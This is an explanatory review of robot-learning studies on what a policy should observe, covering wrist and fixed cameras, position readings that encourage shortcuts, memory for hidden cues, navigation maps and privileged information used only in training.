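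The researchers mainly used two training methods, DAgger and DrQ. DAgger is a form of imitation learning in which the policy acts and an expert then supplies the right action for each situation the policy reached. DrQ is the reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains on shifted images. In the changed scenes, the wrist-camera policies succeeded 97.5 per cent of the time with DAgger and 99.3 per cent with DrQ, compared with 69.3 per cent and 46.9 per cent for the fixed-camera policies. These figures average the middle half of the results, and they are somewhat inflated because they use the three best scores from each training run.

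The imitation result is clearer evidence about transfer because both policies learned the original task about equally well. With reinforcement learning, the fixed-camera policy made little progress even in training when there were distracting objects on the table, so its low score partly reflects a failure to learn the task.

Hsu and colleagues then used imitation learning to train a real arm to pick up a sponge, with the same 360 demonstrations for both cameras. The table shows success rates over 20 attempts for each version of a change.

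| Change | Wrist camera | Fixed camera |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% |
| Table 2.5 cm higher or lower | 82.5% | 47.5% |
| Table 5 cm higher or lower | 57.5% | 5% |
| New distracting objects | 52% | 23% |
| New table textures | 28% | 8% |

The wrist camera helped under every change, but it didn't make the policy robust. New textures caused the most failures, which is unsurprising because the wrist camera still shows the table. Success also fell when the table moved by 5 centimetres, although the sponge would have looked much the same from just above. One possible cause is that both policies also received the hand's height, which changed with the table's.

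A later study, *Giving Robots a Hand* (Kim, Wu and Finn, 2023), confirms that a wrist camera alone does little to help policies work in new surroundings. The researchers trained wrist-camera policies by imitation on robot demonstrations from one setting per task. These policies succeeded only 5 per cent of the time on average in new settings. The researchers then strapped a camera to a person's forearm, filmed the same tasks in many settings, and blacked out the part of every image that would show the hand or the gripper. When they added these videos to the training data, average success rose to 64 per cent. As with randomised images, the improvement came mostly from training on the kinds of scene that appeared in the tests.

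### Two tasks the wrist view cannot solve alone

In a second set of experiments, Hsu and colleagues used the reinforcement-learning algorithm DrQ-v2 to train policies on six simulated tasks adapted from Meta-World, a standard collection for robot arms. Every policy again received the hand's position and the gripper's width. This time, the tests changed the layout by starting objects in positions outside the range used in training.

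In four of the tasks, the wrist camera showed most of what the policy needed. These tasks were pressing a handle, pressing a button, getting a ball into a goal and inserting a peg into a box. The researchers designed the other two to be difficult for a wrist camera:

- In *reach-hard*, the hand has to move to a target that is either to its left or to its right, with equal probability. The target starts outside the wrist camera's view, at the same height as the hand, and the hand can't move up to get a better view. The first image therefore gives no clue which way to go.
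- In *peg-insert-side-hard*, the peg also starts out of view on one side or the other, and the box is further away. Here the hand can move up, and some wrist-camera policies eventually learned to do so in order to find the peg.

The table shows success with objects in new positions, averaged over the middle half of the results from all six tasks.

| Cameras | Success |
|---|---|
| Wrist only | 73.7% |
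| Fixed only | 56.6% |
| Both | 66.3% |
| Both, with an information bottleneck on the fixed view | 87.7% |

The policy with both cameras had more information than the one with only a wrist camera, yet it scored lower overall. That average combines opposite results from the easier and harder tasks. In the four easier tasks, adding the fixed camera lowered success in new positions, clearly for the button and the peg but only slightly for the handle and the ball. In the two hard tasks, the policy with both cameras did much better in the tests than either single-camera policy, and the wrist-only policy did worse than the fixed-only policy even in training.

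### Limiting what the fixed view contributes

The *information bottleneck* in the last row lets the policy use the fixed view but penalises it for using much of it. Instead of a single value, the encoder outputs a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ for each feature, and the policy receives a random number drawn from the normal distribution with those values. Training then minimises

loss = error of the Q-function + β · KL( p(z | o) ‖ N(0, I) )

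where o is the fixed camera's image, z is the list of random features and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence measures how far the features' distribution is from a standard normal distribution, which is the same for every image. For independent normal features it equals

½ Σᵢ (μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − ln σᵢ²)

A feature with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every image has zero penalty, but it is pure noise and gives the policy no information. For the feature to carry information, the encoder has to make its mean depend on the image or reduce its noise, and both increase the penalty.

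Encoding a little information adds only a small penalty. Suppose one feature has a mean of 1 when the target is on the right and −1 when it is on the left, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its sign then gives the correct side about 98 per cent of the time, and the penalty is about 0.82. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.01, so that the feature could also encode a precise position, would raise the penalty to about 4.6. Training will favour the extra precision only if it improves the Q-function enough to outweigh the larger penalty. In *reach-hard*, the policy must distinguish left from right at the start, and the wrist camera can guide the hand once the target is in view.

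The bottleneck discards whatever is least useful during training, which isn't necessarily what will change in a new environment. The right value of β therefore depends on that environment, and Hsu and colleagues chose it using a sample of the test positions. They set β to 500 for the ball task and the hard peg task, and to 10 for the others. They measured the scores on a separate sample, but the result still isn't purely zero-shot, because an engineer who doesn't know the new positions can't tune β this way.

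This tuning probably doesn't account for the whole improvement. The researchers also tried pulling the fixed view's features towards the wrist view's and tuned the strength of that method too, but success reached only 69.8 per cent. The bottleneck worked well only with a wrist view. When they replaced the wrist camera with a second fixed camera and tuned β again, success was 34.5 per cent.

### Removing the position readings

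Hsu and colleagues kept the hand's position in the policy's input. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* tests policies without it. The researchers fine-tuned π0 by imitation on 300 demonstrations of putting a pen into a holder, all on a table 80 centimetres high. They then changed the table's height to 72 and 90 centimetres. All versions also had an overhead camera. The results table shows successes out of 30 attempts.

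| Proprioception | 80 cm | 72 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Height reading corrected for the new table | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Random errors of up to 5 cm added to the height in training | 30 | 24 | 11 |
| Removed | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Removed, with two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30 | 30 | 29 |

The second row is the strongest evidence that the readings caused the failure, because correcting one number restored every success even though the cameras still showed the table at its new height.

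A simplified policy shows how this can happen. Let h be the height of the hand and T the height of the table. The wrist camera shows the distance between them, h − T. Because T is always 80 in the demonstrations, the policy can get the same distance by subtracting 80 from the height reading. Suppose it lowers the hand until this mixture is zero:

w(h − T) + (1 − w)(h − 80)

With T = 80, any w gives the right movement. With T = 72, the hand stops at 80 − 8w. If w is 0.5, it stops at 76 centimetres, 4 above the table, and the gripper misses the pen. Adding 8 to the height reading turns the second term into h − 72 and removes the error. Random errors in the reading during training make it less reliable than the camera, which pushes w towards 1. Relying on the height reading is the same kind of shortcut as in the example with two numbers, except that the misleading input comes from the robot's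 own sensors.

Across the tasks in the study, removing the readings raised average success from 0 to 85 per cent at new table heights and from 6 to 64 per cent when objects moved sideways. Two other imitation-learning policies, ACT and Diffusion Policy, showed the same pattern on the pen task. In familiar conditions, policies did about equally well with and without the readings, so testing only in those conditions would not have revealed the problem.

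For these results, the researchers deliberately recorded all demonstrations with the table at one height and the pen holder in one place, so that any transfer would have to come from the policy's design. When they instead recorded demonstrations at ten heights from 75 to 84 centimetres, the policy with proprioception still succeeded only 12 per cent of the time at 72 and 90 centimetres. Both test heights were outside the demonstrated range, so the experiment doesn't show whether a wider range would have worked.

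### The commands must be relative too

Removing the position readings helped only when the policy's commands specified hand movements relative to the hand's current position. When the commands were absolute hand positions, absolute joint angles or relative joint angles, the policy always succeeded in the training layout but never at new heights or when the holder was moved.

An absolute command such as "lower the hand to 82 centimetres" suits only one table height, whatever the policy's input. Relative joint angles also fail, because the same change in angle can move the hand in a different direction when the arm starts in a different pose. For example, turning a rigid one-metre link by 0.1 radians about one end always moves its tip about 10 centimetres, but the tip moves up or down if the link was horizontal and sideways if it was vertical. An arm reaching a lower table has different joint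 angles, so a policy that outputs the same joint changes for the same image moves the hand the wrong way.

### The cameras must show enough

A policy without position readings relies entirely on its cameras, so *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* tested different camera setups in the pen task, all without position readings.

| Cameras | New table heights | Holder moved 5 or 10 cm |
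|---|---|---|
| Overhead only | 22% | 13% |
| Overhead and one ordinary wrist camera | 87% | 27% |
| Overhead and two wide-angle wrist cameras | 98% | 58% |
| Two wide-angle wrist cameras only | 100% | 100% |

The wide-angle cameras above and below the gripper each covered about 120 degrees, so they showed the holder as well as the pen. With both in view, the overhead camera only lowered the success rate. In harder tests, with the table at 100 centimetres or the holder 20 centimetres from its usual place, the policy succeeded 100 and 80 per cent of the time, respectively, without the overhead camera and never with it. When the table rises, the hand can rise with it to restore a familiar wrist view, but moving the hand can't restore the overhead view.

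The test without an overhead camera covers only one task, with a small set of objects. That task resembles pressing a button more than *reach-hard* in Hsu and colleagues' experiments. *Assessing the Marginal Utility of Exocentric Head Views* (2026) similarly concludes that, for robots with wide-angle wrist cameras, a head camera becomes useful when it shows parts of the layout that the wrist cameras miss.

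Wrist cameras are usually harder to do without. In *TAVIS* (2026), a simulated benchmark for imitation-trained robots, retraining policies without wrist cameras cut success from 47.1 to 27.5 per cent for robots with a moving head camera and from 38.8 to 22.5 per cent for robots with a fixed one.

Switching off the fixed camera after training is no substitute for training without it. OpenVLA-OFT is a policy trained with both a wrist camera and a fixed camera. When *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) removed the fixed camera's view, success fell from 97 per cent to 43 per cent. Removing the wrist view instead cut it to 15 per cent.

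Removing the position readings makes a policy less dependent on layout but doesn't protect it from changes in appearance, which the height tests don't measure. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* warns that its vision-only policies can be sensitive to the background, so moving the robot and its table to another place may require more fine-tuning. In tasks that use one arm of a two-armed robot, an unfamiliar view from the idle arm's camera sometimes made that arm move unexpectedly.

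### Keeping the readings but learning less from them

In *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) agree that position readings can make a policy rely less on vision, but they argue for changing the training instead of the input. Their experiments used imitation learning. In one test, a vision-only policy carried out a simulated assembly task, and for ten steps the researchers replaced its actions with those of a policy that also had the readings. The switch made little difference during a steady movement, but it caused many more failures when the arm was changing from one movement to the next, for example when it had to locate the base for the part it was holding.

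The researchers think this happens because the image changes only slightly at these moments, while the readings change clearly. Training can reduce the network's error faster by adjusting the part that processes the readings, so the part that processes images learns less.

Their method, GAP, first divides each demonstration into stretches of steady movement. A small network then estimates the probability ρ that a given step belongs to a transition between them. While the policy trains, each update to the weights ω that process the readings becomes

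ω ← ω − λ(1 − ρ) η ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the imitation error, η is the usual learning rate and λ sets the overall strength. The method averages ρ over each batch of examples. If λ is 1 and ρ is 0.9, the weights for the readings change by only a tenth of the usual amount, while the weights for the images change as normal. The finished policy still receives all the readings.

The table shows Lu and colleagues' success rates, averaged over four simulated tasks, first with objects in the usual range of positions and then in a different range.

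| Policy | Usual positions | New positions |
|---|---|---|
| Images only | 64% | 58% |
| Images and readings | 53% | 43% |
| Images and readings, trained with GAP | 74% | 69% |

Adding the readings in the ordinary way made the policy worse than the vision-only policy, as in the pen experiment, but adding them with GAP made it better. The ranking was the same on two real-robot tasks, where GAP succeeded 15 times out of 20 on each and the vision-only policy 12 times. GAP's advantage is about as large in the usual positions as in the new ones, so it mainly shows that the policy learned the tasks better. Because the hand always started in the same place, the experiments also don't show how well GAP would work at a new table height, where the readings themselves become unfamiliar.

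### A starting pose that decides which hand to use

Another way to keep the readings is to change the demonstrations. In *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation*, Jung and Park (2026) fine-tuned vision-language-action models by imitation to have a simulated humanoid robot pick up an apple with either hand and put it on a plate. In the first set of demonstrations, the robot usually started in one pose when the apple was on its left and in another when it was on its right. The policy learned to choose a hand partly from the robot's starting pose, and sometimes reached with the right hand for an apple on the left.

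The researchers then recorded new demonstrations from eight starting poses and paired each pose with both apple positions. Average success over six test poses rose from 5.8 to 63.3 per cent with only a head camera, and from 14.2 to 72.5 per cent with both head and wrist cameras. The two sets contained almost the same number of demonstrations, 306 and 304, so the gain did not come from more data.

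A further test shows that the starting pose directly influenced which hand the robot used. From one pose, the robot reached with its right hand in 7 of 8 attempts when the apple was on the left. After the researchers set two joints of the right arm to their values in a different pose, it did so in none of 4 attempts. The opposite swap raised the rate from 0 of 12 to 7 of 7. Changing two other joints made almost no difference.

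Removing the position readings might not have solved this problem, because the robot's cameras can also show the pose of its arms. Wrist cameras raised average success over 17 starting poses from 61.5 to 76.8 per cent, but lowered success from 85 to 60 per cent in the pose that favoured the right hand. Jung and Park tested one task on one kind of robot, and some of the joint-swapping tests had very few attempts.

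### When a camera fails

Position readings help most when the robot loses its camera images. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T, by imitation, each with and without position readings. When the cameras worked, the readings made almost no difference on LIBERO's tasks, and all four policies succeeded at least 94 per cent of the time.

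The researchers then blacked out one camera from the start of the task. When the outside camera was black, π0.5 succeeded 23 per cent of the time with the position readings and 13 per cent without them, while GR00T succeeded 45 per cent of the time with them and 33 per cent without them. When the wrist camera was black, π0.5 succeeded 21 per cent of the time with the readings and GR00T 8 per cent, and neither model ever succeeded without them.

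The difference was larger when the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed. π0.5 then succeeded in 77 per cent of attempts with the readings and 20 per cent without. It dropped the object in 4 per cent of attempts with the readings and 29 per cent without. On a real arm with the outside camera blacked out, it succeeded in nine of ten attempts with the readings and none without.

The readings helped much less when a camera froze on an old image. They also couldn't replace information about objects, because they describe only the robot. When Suh and colleagues hid the objects from the wrist camera, success was at most 2.7 per cent, with or without the readings. When they hid most of the robot's arm from the outside camera, the readings raised the success of π0.5 from 19 to 63 per cent. Each version of each model was trained only once, so the exact differences are uncertain.

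Readings of the arm's own position can help a little even when the cameras work. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*, fine-tuned π0.5 by imitation on 45 simulated kitchen tasks. Success was 54.6 per cent without the readings and between 55.7 and 57.7 per cent across five ways of adding the current reading. Only the largest gain was statistically distinguishable from zero.

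Zhao and colleagues found that recent movements were more useful than the current position. On 20 multi-stage tasks, a policy that received the last eight readings succeeded 39.0 per cent of the time, while one that received eight copies of the current reading succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time. Much longer histories lowered performance. The tests used new episodes of familiar tasks, so the results show how well a policy learned a task, not whether it would transfer to a changed layout.

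### What explains the different results

The studies changed different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. In the pen task, the table height changed, so the actions the policy had learned to match to the hand's position readings were wrong throughout. In the GAP experiments, the objects moved but the hand still started in its usual place, so the readings were mostly familiar and the main problem was that the policy relied on them too much. In the camera-fault experiments, the layout was the same as in training, so the policy could still rely on the readings when an image disappeared.

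How misleading a position reading becomes also depends on the demonstrations. In the pen task, the height reading could fully replace looking at the table. In Hsu and colleagues' experiments, the hand and the object both started in varied positions, and wrist-camera policies that received the hand's absolute position still coped with most changes in table height. The varied starting positions are only a likely explanation, because the studies differ in other ways, including the pen task's use of an overhead camera.

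An engineer can also remove the misleading part of a reading and keep the rest. Alvarez, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *When Absolute State Fails*, tried this with a real robot that stands fallen bottles upright on shop shelves. Its arm moves along two rails, so the rail positions depend on which shelf and which bottle it is working on. One version of the policy received the rail positions relative to where the arm started:

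s′ₜ = sₜ − s₀

This reading goes from 0 to 10 whether the arm rises from 40 centimetres to 50 or from 120 to 130. It still shows how far the arm has moved, but not which shelf the arm is at.

All the policies learned by imitation from the same 2,500 demonstrations. With absolute rail readings, the robot succeeded in 5 per cent of attempts in familiar positions. In new positions, its movements became so dangerous that Alvarez and colleagues stopped the test and scored it as zero. Without rail readings, it succeeded in 20 per cent of attempts in both familiar and new positions. With rail readings relative to the start, it succeeded in 50 per cent of attempts in familiar positions and 25 per cent in new ones. The researchers changed the format of the commands along with the readings, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. They left the arm's other joint readings absolute in every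 version, because these don't depend on where the arm starts on the rails.

Some readings contain no information about location. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, where a black strip hid the gripper from the wrist camera, the policy also received a signal for whether the gripper was open or closed. Without this signal, success fell from 54 to 29 per cent, often because the robot kept trying to grasp an object it was already holding. A closed gripper gives the same signal at any table height, so removing the signal took away information the policy needed without making it less dependent on the layout.

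## When does a policy need the global information that its view leaves out?

Leaving information out of a view costs a policy nothing if it can still work out the best action from what it sees and remembers. Let hₜ be everything the policy has observed and done up to time t, and let a\*(s) be the best action in latent state s. The condition is that some function f satisfies

f(hₜ) = a\*(sₜ)

in every situation that the policy reaches by following f. If several actions are equally good, f only has to return one of them. The condition fails as soon as two situations with the same history need different actions. For a policy without memory, hₜ shrinks to the current observation, so the condition is harder to meet.

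Leaving a feature out of the view helps transfer when the feature predicted the right action in training, the policy would have relied on it, and it no longer predicts the right action in the new environment. Whether a policy needs a feature is a separate question from whether the feature keeps its meaning, so there are four possible combinations.

| Needed? | Stable? | Example | Effect of leaving it out |
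|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A sign at the start of a corridor shows which way to turn at the end | The policy sometimes fails, in old and new environments alike |
| Yes | No | Only a ceiling camera shows which passage is open, and someone moves the camera | The policy fails without the picture and may fail with it |
| No | Yes | An overhead camera, fixed to the table, shows a block that the wrist camera also shows | Little change in transfer, though the speed of learning may differ |
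| No | No | A reading gives the hand's height, the wrist camera shows the table, and the table's height changes | Transfer improves |

For the case in the second row, neither including the picture nor removing it solves the problem. The engineer has to vary the camera's position in training, or convert the picture into something whose meaning stays constant, such as the direction of the open passage relative to the robot.

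### A sign that the robot can no longer see

Suppose a robot drives down a corridor that ends in a T-junction. The goal is on the left or the right with equal probability, and a sign at the entrance shows which. At the junction the sign is out of view, so the robot's camera shows the same picture in both cases. If a policy without memory turns left with probability q, its chance of success is

½q + ½(1 − q) = ½

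No value of q improves on this, and neither does more training or a larger network. A policy that keeps the sign in memory can succeed every time.

The same example shows how unreliable a needed feature must become before hiding it helps. Suppose the sign was always right in training but is right with probability p in a new building. A policy that follows the sign succeeds with probability p, while a policy trained without it succeeds half the time. Hiding the sign therefore helps only if p is below ½, so a sign that is right 80 per cent of the time is worth keeping.

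Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, trained reinforcement-learning agents with two kinds of memory on a simulated version of this corridor. An LSTM compresses the past into a list of numbers that it updates at every step, while a transformer takes the whole history as input. The transformer agents remembered the cue over corridors of up to 1,500 steps. The LSTM agents began to fail at 250 steps, where they scored below the best memoryless policy.

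The researchers then moved the cue one step to the left of the starting point, so that the agent had to fetch it before heading right. With a corridor of about 250 steps, both kinds of agent failed. The transformers could evidently store the cue for that long, but the step to the left brings a reward only at the far end of the corridor, and the agents didn't learn to connect the two. The robot-arm tasks in which Hsu and colleagues hid the target from the wrist camera are similar, since a policy that lacks information may first have to learn to look for it.

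Memory also worked less well with images. In one task, the agent saw a colour, collected apples and then had to pick the matching door. When the delay between seeing the colour and choosing a door exceeded about 120 steps, success rates stayed close to one in three, which a policy without memory can achieve. The frequent rewards for apples made the single reward for the right door a weak signal.

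### How little a policy has to remember

A policy rarely needs to remember everything it has seen. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation Under Partial Observability* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) works out the least that a policy must remember to imitate a given expert. Two histories can share a memory state if they end in the same observation, the expert would take the same action after both, and they remain interchangeable after any later observation that could follow both. When this rule sorts histories into groups that don't overlap, the policy only has to store which group its history is in.

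In one of their examples, a robot sees which of two sides to grasp an object from and which of two slots to put it in, then waits. While it waits, it must remember both choices (two bits), even though neither affects what it does then. After the grasp, it needs to remember only the slot (one bit), and after the placement, neither. If the slot will be shown again just before the placement, the robot doesn't have to remember it.

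Their experiments confirm that a policy can discard much of the information about its environment. In a simulated task with up to 512 possible object weights, the weight never affected the expert's choice of action, and the imitation-trained policies carried at most 0.1 bits of memory during the grasp. Learning to keep the information a policy does need was harder. With image inputs and a long wait, ordinary imitation retained that information in only 1 of 16 training runs, and the robot succeeded 14 per cent of the time. When the researchers also trained the memory to predict the expert's later actions, 13 of 16 runs retained it and success rose to 65 per cent. Ordinary training may therefore fail to find a suitable f even when one exists.

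### Maps and memory in navigation

Navigation gives the cleanest comparison of policies with and without a map. In *Beyond Specialization*, Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a simulated wheeled robot on four types of computer-generated floor plan. Its main sensor was a laser scanner rather than a camera, and every policy also received the direction and distance of the goal. Some policies had a memory, and some received directions from a route planner that used the full map. These directions were five arrows covering the next 2.5 metres of the shortest route. The table shows success rates on new floor plans of the same types.

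| Extra input | Open areas | Mazes | All four types |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 70.3% | 90.2% |
| Memory | 98.7% | 81.0% | 93.5% |
| Directions from the map | 98.9% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| Both | 98.9% | 97.0% | 98.3% |

In open areas the robot could head for the goal and steer around obstacles, so the map added nothing. In mazes the direct line often led into a dead end, and the laser scan didn't show the way around. Memory helped a little over a third as much as the map, because the robot had to try a dead end before it could avoid it. Memory also helped in single runs on a real robot. A policy without memory drove into the same dead end twice and never reached the goal, while a policy with memory left the dead end, explored briefly and reached the goal.

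The format of the map information probably mattered too. A network that received the whole floor plan with absolute coordinates could have memorised routes through particular mazes. The planner instead converted the map into an arrow along the route, which means the same thing in every building. However, Jestel and colleagues didn't test a policy that received the raw map.

Policies with memory can also outperform policies with a map if the map is limited. Yang, Frivik and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory*, trained simulated robots on depth images, in which each pixel gives a distance. Policies with a memory designed to combine views from different positions succeeded 78.3 per cent of the time, compared with 60.4 per cent for policies with a map of their surroundings and a record of their recent path, and 38.2 per cent for policies with four stacked frames. The path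 record covered about 20 metres, so a robot relying on it in a 30-metre corridor could lose track of where it had been and start going in circles.

The best policy also processed its images differently, so memory accounts for only part of the improvement. When Yang and colleagues replaced the stacked frames with memory and changed nothing else, success rose from 38.2 to 66.3 per cent. This large gain shows that a few frames help little when the relevant view is tens of metres back.

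### Knowing where you are

In these two studies, a separate system measured the robot's position and updated the goal's direction and distance, so the robots didn't have to work out where the goal was. *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* (Partsey, Wijmans and colleagues, 2022) tested navigation without that measurement. A simulated robot had to reach a point such as "5 metres ahead and 2 to the left" of where it started, inside scans of real buildings it had never visited. The policy had a memory but no map, and learned by reinforcement learning from noisy depth images.

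With exact readings of its position and heading relative to the start, the robot succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced these readings with estimates from a network that compared successive camera images, the success rate fell to 64 per cent. A better estimator, with a larger network and ten times as much training data, raised it to 96 per cent.

Small errors matter because they accumulate. The robot moved 25 centimetres per forward step and had to stop within 36 centimetres of the goal. If the estimator were wrong by one centimetre in the same direction at every forward step, its error would reach 36 centimetres after 36 steps, or 9 metres of travel.

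The estimates also transferred worse than the policy did. In a second collection of scanned buildings, the policy succeeded in 94.4 per cent of attempts with exact readings and 79.4 per cent with estimates. The network that turned images into numbers was the weak point, as in Petropoulakis and colleagues' grasping experiment. On a real robot, without further training, the system covered 92 per cent of the distance to the goal on average but stopped close enough in only one of nine attempts.

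The navigating robot needed its position readings because it usually couldn't see its goal. But the robot arm in the pen task could see both the pen and its holder, and removing its position readings made it transfer much better. The navigating robot's readings also started from zero in every building, like the relative rail readings of Alvarez and colleagues' bottle robot, so they meant the same thing in each one.

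An agent that knows its position still needs to see its surroundings. In *EDEN* (2025), reinforcement-learning agents that received their exact coordinates crossed an open room easily but, with limited training, failed to adapt to the position of a wall. A map can also be useful without being accurate everywhere. *Macro-Action Topological Navigation under Noisy Localization using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a "globally wrong but locally consistent map can be enough". Its agent records each object where it first appears and never corrects the map. The agent's position estimate drifts, but the recorded positions of nearby objects are off by similar amounts, so their relative positions stay usable.

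### Views that stop too soon

A view can also leave out too much because its range is short. *EgoGen* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) used reinforcement learning to train virtual people to walk to a target in cluttered rooms. One version received a map of the floor around the person, reaching 0.8 metres. Another received the distances to the nearest obstacles along a fan of rays, reaching 7 metres ahead.

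| Input | Success |
|---|---|
| Local map, 0.8 m | 78% |
| Local map, 7 m | 4% |
| Rays, 7 m | 95% |

The researchers explain the gap between 78 and 95 per cent by saying that local information can trap an agent, for example behind a wall that it doesn't detect until it is too close. That is plausible, but range alone doesn't explain the results, because extending the map to 7 metres almost eliminated success (middle row). Extending the map's reach from 0.8 to 7 metres at the same resolution gives it about 77 times as many cells, and the researchers suggest that this growth hinders learning. The rays are also centred on the agent and contain no absolute positions. The experiment therefore supports using a longer view in a compact format, but it doesn't show that the policy needs global information.

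*BeyondEgo* provides more direct evidence that a policy can need information its own view leaves out. An outside camera more than doubled a humanoid robot's success in altered scenes. The researchers designed all five tasks so that the robot's own view would miss something it needed. In one, the robot backs out of a corridor and must turn into the correct branch, which its head camera faces away from. In another, furniture hides which of two passages leads to the target table. In a third, the robot must sidestep obstacles near its feet, below the camera's view.

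The position of the outside camera also mattered. For the corridor task, the researchers trained three policies, each with the camera in a different place. All three succeeded in all ten familiar scenes. In 40 altered scenes, the policy with the central camera succeeded 77.5 per cent of the time, the one with the right camera 72.5 per cent and the one with the left camera 60 per cent. Only the central camera covered the whole task area. The policies learned by imitation and acted on current images without a memory of earlier ones, so the study doesn't show whether a robot that looked around first could manage without the outside camera. It also can't show how often ordinary tasks have hidden cues, because the researchers chose these tasks for having them.

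### Global information in training only

An engineer can use global information to train a policy in a simulator even if the finished policy receives only images. The simulator already computes the full latent state, so it is available to the training procedure as *privileged information*.

Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues proposed one way to do this in *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017). Many reinforcement-learning methods train a policy together with a Q-function but need the Q-function only during training, so it can receive the state s while the policy receives the image o. The Q-function learns to match the target

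y = r + γ Q(s′, π(o′))

and training adjusts the policy so that Q(s, π(o)) rises. The Q-function doesn't have to find the block in the image before it can judge an action, so its estimates can become accurate sooner. After training, the engineer discards it and keeps the policy.

Giving the Q-function global information makes learning easier but doesn't give the policy the information it lacks. At the T-junction, the Q-function receives the goal's position, so it assigns a left turn a value of 1 when the goal is on the left and 0 when it is on the right. The policy receives the same image in both cases, so left and right turns both have an average value of ½ given that image.

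Another method trains a *teacher* policy on the state and then trains an image-based *student* to imitate it. This method can also fail at the T-junction. The teacher turns left half the time and right half the time, and a student without memory can at best copy these proportions. If training minimises squared error on a steering angle, the student may learn the average of the two turns and drive straight into the wall. The teacher also will not demonstrate how to look for a sign, because it already receives the goal's position. The minimum-memory theorem of Li, Xu and colleagues does not cover such cases, because it assumes that the observed history always determines what the expert does.

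Privileged information can also enter through the reward. Jestel and colleagues rewarded all the policies in the table for progress along the planned route, including those that received no directions from the map. Partsey and colleagues rewarded their robot for shortening the walking distance to the goal, which the simulator computed from the building's layout.

This information can take forms other than a list of numbers. While training its best policy, *BeyondEgo* also trained a network to predict features of what both cameras would show 0.6 seconds later, then discarded the network after training. The policy succeeded 92 per cent of the time in familiar scenes and 65 per cent in altered ones, compared with 84 and 55 per cent for a policy that had the same two cameras but was trained without the predictor.

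### A teacher that uses markers and a student that doesn't

Kajitsuka, Murooka and Kanehiro (2026), in *ReDOA*, apply the teacher-student method to real robot arms in four stages:

1. In simulation, reinforcement learning trains a teacher on a state vector. Depending on the task, this includes the arms' joint positions and speeds, the positions of their tools, and the object's current and previous pose.
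2. The teacher controls the real arms. A board of printed markers on the object lets a camera measure its pose, and the system records the camera's images and the teacher's actions.
3. Software paints over the markers in the recorded images with the object's own colour.
4. Imitation learning trains a student that receives one camera image and the joint angles.

The table compares the student with a policy trained on the same number of human demonstrations. Each success rate comes from 50 attempts, and the times cover only successful attempts.

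| Task | Student of the teacher | Trained on human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating a box | 70%, 8.8 s | 76%, 20.3 s |
| Opening a drawer | 64%, 2.8 s | 78%, 5.5 s |
| Rolling a cylinder | 68%, 8.0 s | 72%, 9.8 s |

The student was faster on every task but somewhat less reliable. Kajitsuka and colleagues suspect that the teacher's efficient movements passed too close to the object, which led to collisions from unfamiliar starting positions. A student that learned from simulated images rotated the box only 14 per cent of the time, even with twice as many demonstrations. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning directly from images, in simulation only. For the same number of steps, it took 26 hours, compared with 12 for reinforcement learning from the state vector, and ended with a lower return.

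Unlike the teacher, the student was sensitive to changes in appearance. When the researchers skipped the painting stage, the student succeeded 73 per cent of the time with markers on the box and 53 per cent without them. A teacher that receives accurate poses can teach good movements, but its student still has to learn which parts of the image matter. Kajitsuka and colleagues point out that the teacher could collect new demonstrations under new lighting without retraining, though they did not try this.

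### Does anyone still have to design a state?

In *ReDOA*, images remove the need for a hand-designed state only after the student has been trained. The finished student needs no markers or object coordinates. To train it, however, engineers chose the quantities in the teacher's state vector, arranged a way to measure them on the real object, and wrote a four-part reward that included the object's progress towards its target and the distance from the hands to suitable contact points. A new task may need a new state vector and a new reward.

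The method still saves work when a robot handles hundreds of identical boxes, because only one box needs markers for the demonstrations. It doesn't extend to objects whose state nobody can measure or simulate well. Kajitsuka and colleagues name cloth and folded cardboard as examples, and Scheikl and colleagues also found that image policies did better than state-vector policies on soft materials.

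A policy can be trained without any designed input, as DQN was on Atari, but this can be much harder. When Li, Zhao and colleagues trained their virtual people directly on depth images, they got 8 per cent success, compared with 92 per cent with the rays. They attribute this to the large number of possible movements. The rays are a small hand-designed input, because someone had to decide that a walking person needs distances to obstacles, measured in a flat fan from the eyes.
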